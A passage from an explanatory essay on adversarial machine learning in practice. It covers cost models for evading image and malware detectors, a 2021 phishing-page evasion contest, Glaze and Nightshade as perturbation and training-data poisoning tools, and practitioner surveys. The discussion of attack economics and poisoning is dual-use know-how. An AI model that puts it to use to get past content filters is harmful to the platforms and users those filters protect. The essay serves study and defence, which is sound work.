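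| Attempts before the defender recognises the tool | Cost per success | Cost per success if optimisation were free |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $80.20 | $80.00 |
| 50,000 | $1.00 | $0.80 |

Making the outputs more varied saves the attacker about $79 per success, while making optimisation free saves 20 cents. Even so, much of the research on efficient attacks reduces the cost of optimisation.

A 2021 evasion contest gives some idea of how much human labour matters. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by changing the pages' code without changing their appearance, so the contest did not test machine vision. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

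| Final rank | Queries | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, last submission on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | First submission on day 31, last on day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, last submission on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, submissions from day 17 to day 42 |

The rules rewarded teams for using few queries, but a real attacker might prefer the fourth team's method. At a hypothetical $0.001 per query, its 9,982 queries would cost about $10, far less than a day of an expert's time. Research papers often leave out the expert's labour. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27% did not mention costs.

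Berlin's argument was about malware, and it probably applies less strongly to images, because an altered picture only has to look right to people, while an altered program still has to run. Very different universal perturbations are also easy to make for the same network. And Berlin was writing before AI agents could build attacks on unfamiliar defences, as they did for some of those in AutoAdvExBench. If agents can also write tools with varied outputs, the laborious part will take less work.

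The researcher Battista Biggio replied that automatic searches over realistic changes could still reveal blind spots in complex systems. He added that his group had never tried to get past a complete commercial antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides had different attackers in mind. Sophos worries about attacks on many customers at once, while many research papers assume a subtle attacker who may need to succeed only once.

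### Why optimised attacks may be missing from the record

Attackers may be using these attacks without anyone noticing. A finished adversarial image carries no record of how it was made, and added noise could come from a gradient or a photo editor. A transfer attack leaves no series of similar queries in the logs, and if its one image works, nothing triggers the filter to save it for review. The control test by Yuan and colleagues makes this explanation unlikely for the Chinese adverts they studied, but the phishing pages have had no comparable test.

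Attackers may also have had no need for better methods. Berlin asked why Sophos should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection. Attackers likewise have little reason to learn a harder method while noise and blurring work. That could change if defenders fixed the simple weaknesses or made the consequences of failure worse.

The cost of failure can change which attack is the better choice. In an invented example, an attacker loses a $2 account for every flagged upload. A free editing trick that works 30% of the time then costs about $4.67 per success, while an optimised image that costs $0.04 per attempt and works 90% of the time costs about $0.27 per success. Without the penalty, the editing trick is free and therefore the better choice.

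What happened to the advertisers' accounts suggests that they lost little when they failed. By the end of August 2018, 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. Baidu had closed 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts, yet advertisers there used the same sort of tricks. They must have been able to get new accounts cheaply, or lacked the skills for a better method. Yuan and colleagues found hundreds of hijacked accounts on the two platforms. The new users paid no registration fee for these, but someone had to steal them.

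The record is therefore better evidence of attackers' past incentives than of what they will do next. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) describes illicit promotion as an arms race in which the methods keep moving between platforms and types of content. Spammers also don't need to understand gradients if they can download a finished tool.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists already use such tools. Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng of the University of Chicago developed Glaze and Nightshade, which make small changes to a picture before the artist publishes it. The university's *Fighting back against AI piracy* presents both programs as a way to protect original work from image generators.

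Glaze is meant to prevent an image generator from learning an artist's style. According to VentureBeat, it subtly alters the pixels so that machine-learning algorithms register something else. University of Chicago Magazine describes a demonstration in which a model trained on protected pictures by the concept artist Karla Ortiz produced an abstract swirl vaguely like a Van Gogh instead of her realistic figures and strong contrasts.

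Nightshade is more aggressive. It alters pictures to damage models that train on them, which makes it a poisoning attack rather than an attempt to fool a model that is already trained. According to Tech Newsday's *University of Chicago "Nightshade" poisons AI to protect artists*, the aim is to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that companies prefer to pay artists for licences. The defences described earlier work in a similar way, by making each successful attack require more resources.

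Demand for Glaze and Nightshade has been high. Zhao told an audience that people had downloaded Glaze five million times in 21 months, and University of Chicago Magazine reports a later total of almost seven million. DevX's *University of Chicago lab protects artists* reports more than 1.6 million downloads of Nightshade. Download counts don't measure how many people use the tools, since one artist may download several versions and another may install the program and never use it. The number of protected pictures could be much higher or lower than these totals.

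The downloads support Berlin's claim about where the expense lies, but they also show that later users can quickly be spared it. A university team built the tools and gave them away, so each artist needs only some computing time. Nothing prevents someone from packaging an attack on content filters in the same way. However, a widely used tool gives defenders many examples to study, and its outputs may share a recognisable pattern.

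The protection has a basic weakness: once a company has copied a picture, the artist can't update the perturbation in that copy, but the company can keep trying new ways to remove it. Simple filters may help, as they did against VISTA images, although VISTA had a different goal, so that result doesn't show how well Glaze would survive. The company could also use stronger methods. Protecting a picture for years is therefore much harder than keeping a spam picture online for an afternoon.

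### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build or protect machine-learning systems have mostly found little concern about these attacks. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations. Apruzzese and colleagues report that most of those interviewed did not know how to respond to questions about adversarial machine learning and were mainly worried about poisoned training data. A year later, Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 practitioners and found low awareness of security and privacy threats. Many developers admitted that they had never thought about securing their models.

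In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues concluded from interviews that most developers did not understand the subject well enough to secure a working system, although a third of them felt insecure about it. The same year, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and they usually asked why they should bother. Sun and colleagues examined mobile apps in 2021 and found that 41% of those containing machine-learning models did nothing to protect them. Anyone who extracts an unprotected model from an app can mount a white-box attack on it.

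Incident records and field studies from 2020 to 2022 contain nothing to suggest that anywhere near 30% of cyberattacks involved poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Industry analysts at Gartner had predicted in 2020 that the share would reach that level by 2022.

More recently, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) turned to the reasons behind practitioners' priorities. For its industry study, the researchers interviewed professionals about their security concerns and compared the answers with their backgrounds. They set out to test, among other hypotheses, whether

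- a background in security, machine learning or privacy affects how worried someone is,
- companies' current security policies follow good practice for these threats,
- time, money and ethics influence whether companies adopt protective measures, and
- the accuracy, speed and performance of the models influence it too.

These questions are useful because defences have drawbacks, such as the accuracy lost through adversarial training. A company that had never seen an attack might reasonably refuse to accept that loss. If people's backgrounds strongly affect how concerned they are about attacks, survey results will depend on whom the researchers invite. Security specialists and model developers could give very different answers about the same company.

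Interviews can't establish how often attacks happen. The surveys asked about machine learning in general, so a participant may have been thinking of a fraud detector or a language model rather than an image filter. Companies may forbid employees to discuss incidents. A team that has never considered the threat is also unlikely to have looked for it in its logs, which makes its answers about attacks less reliable. A questionnaire would show a similar lack of concern at Sophos, which gave adversarial examples a low priority after weighing them against other attacks, and among the many developers in the 2021 study who had never considered them.
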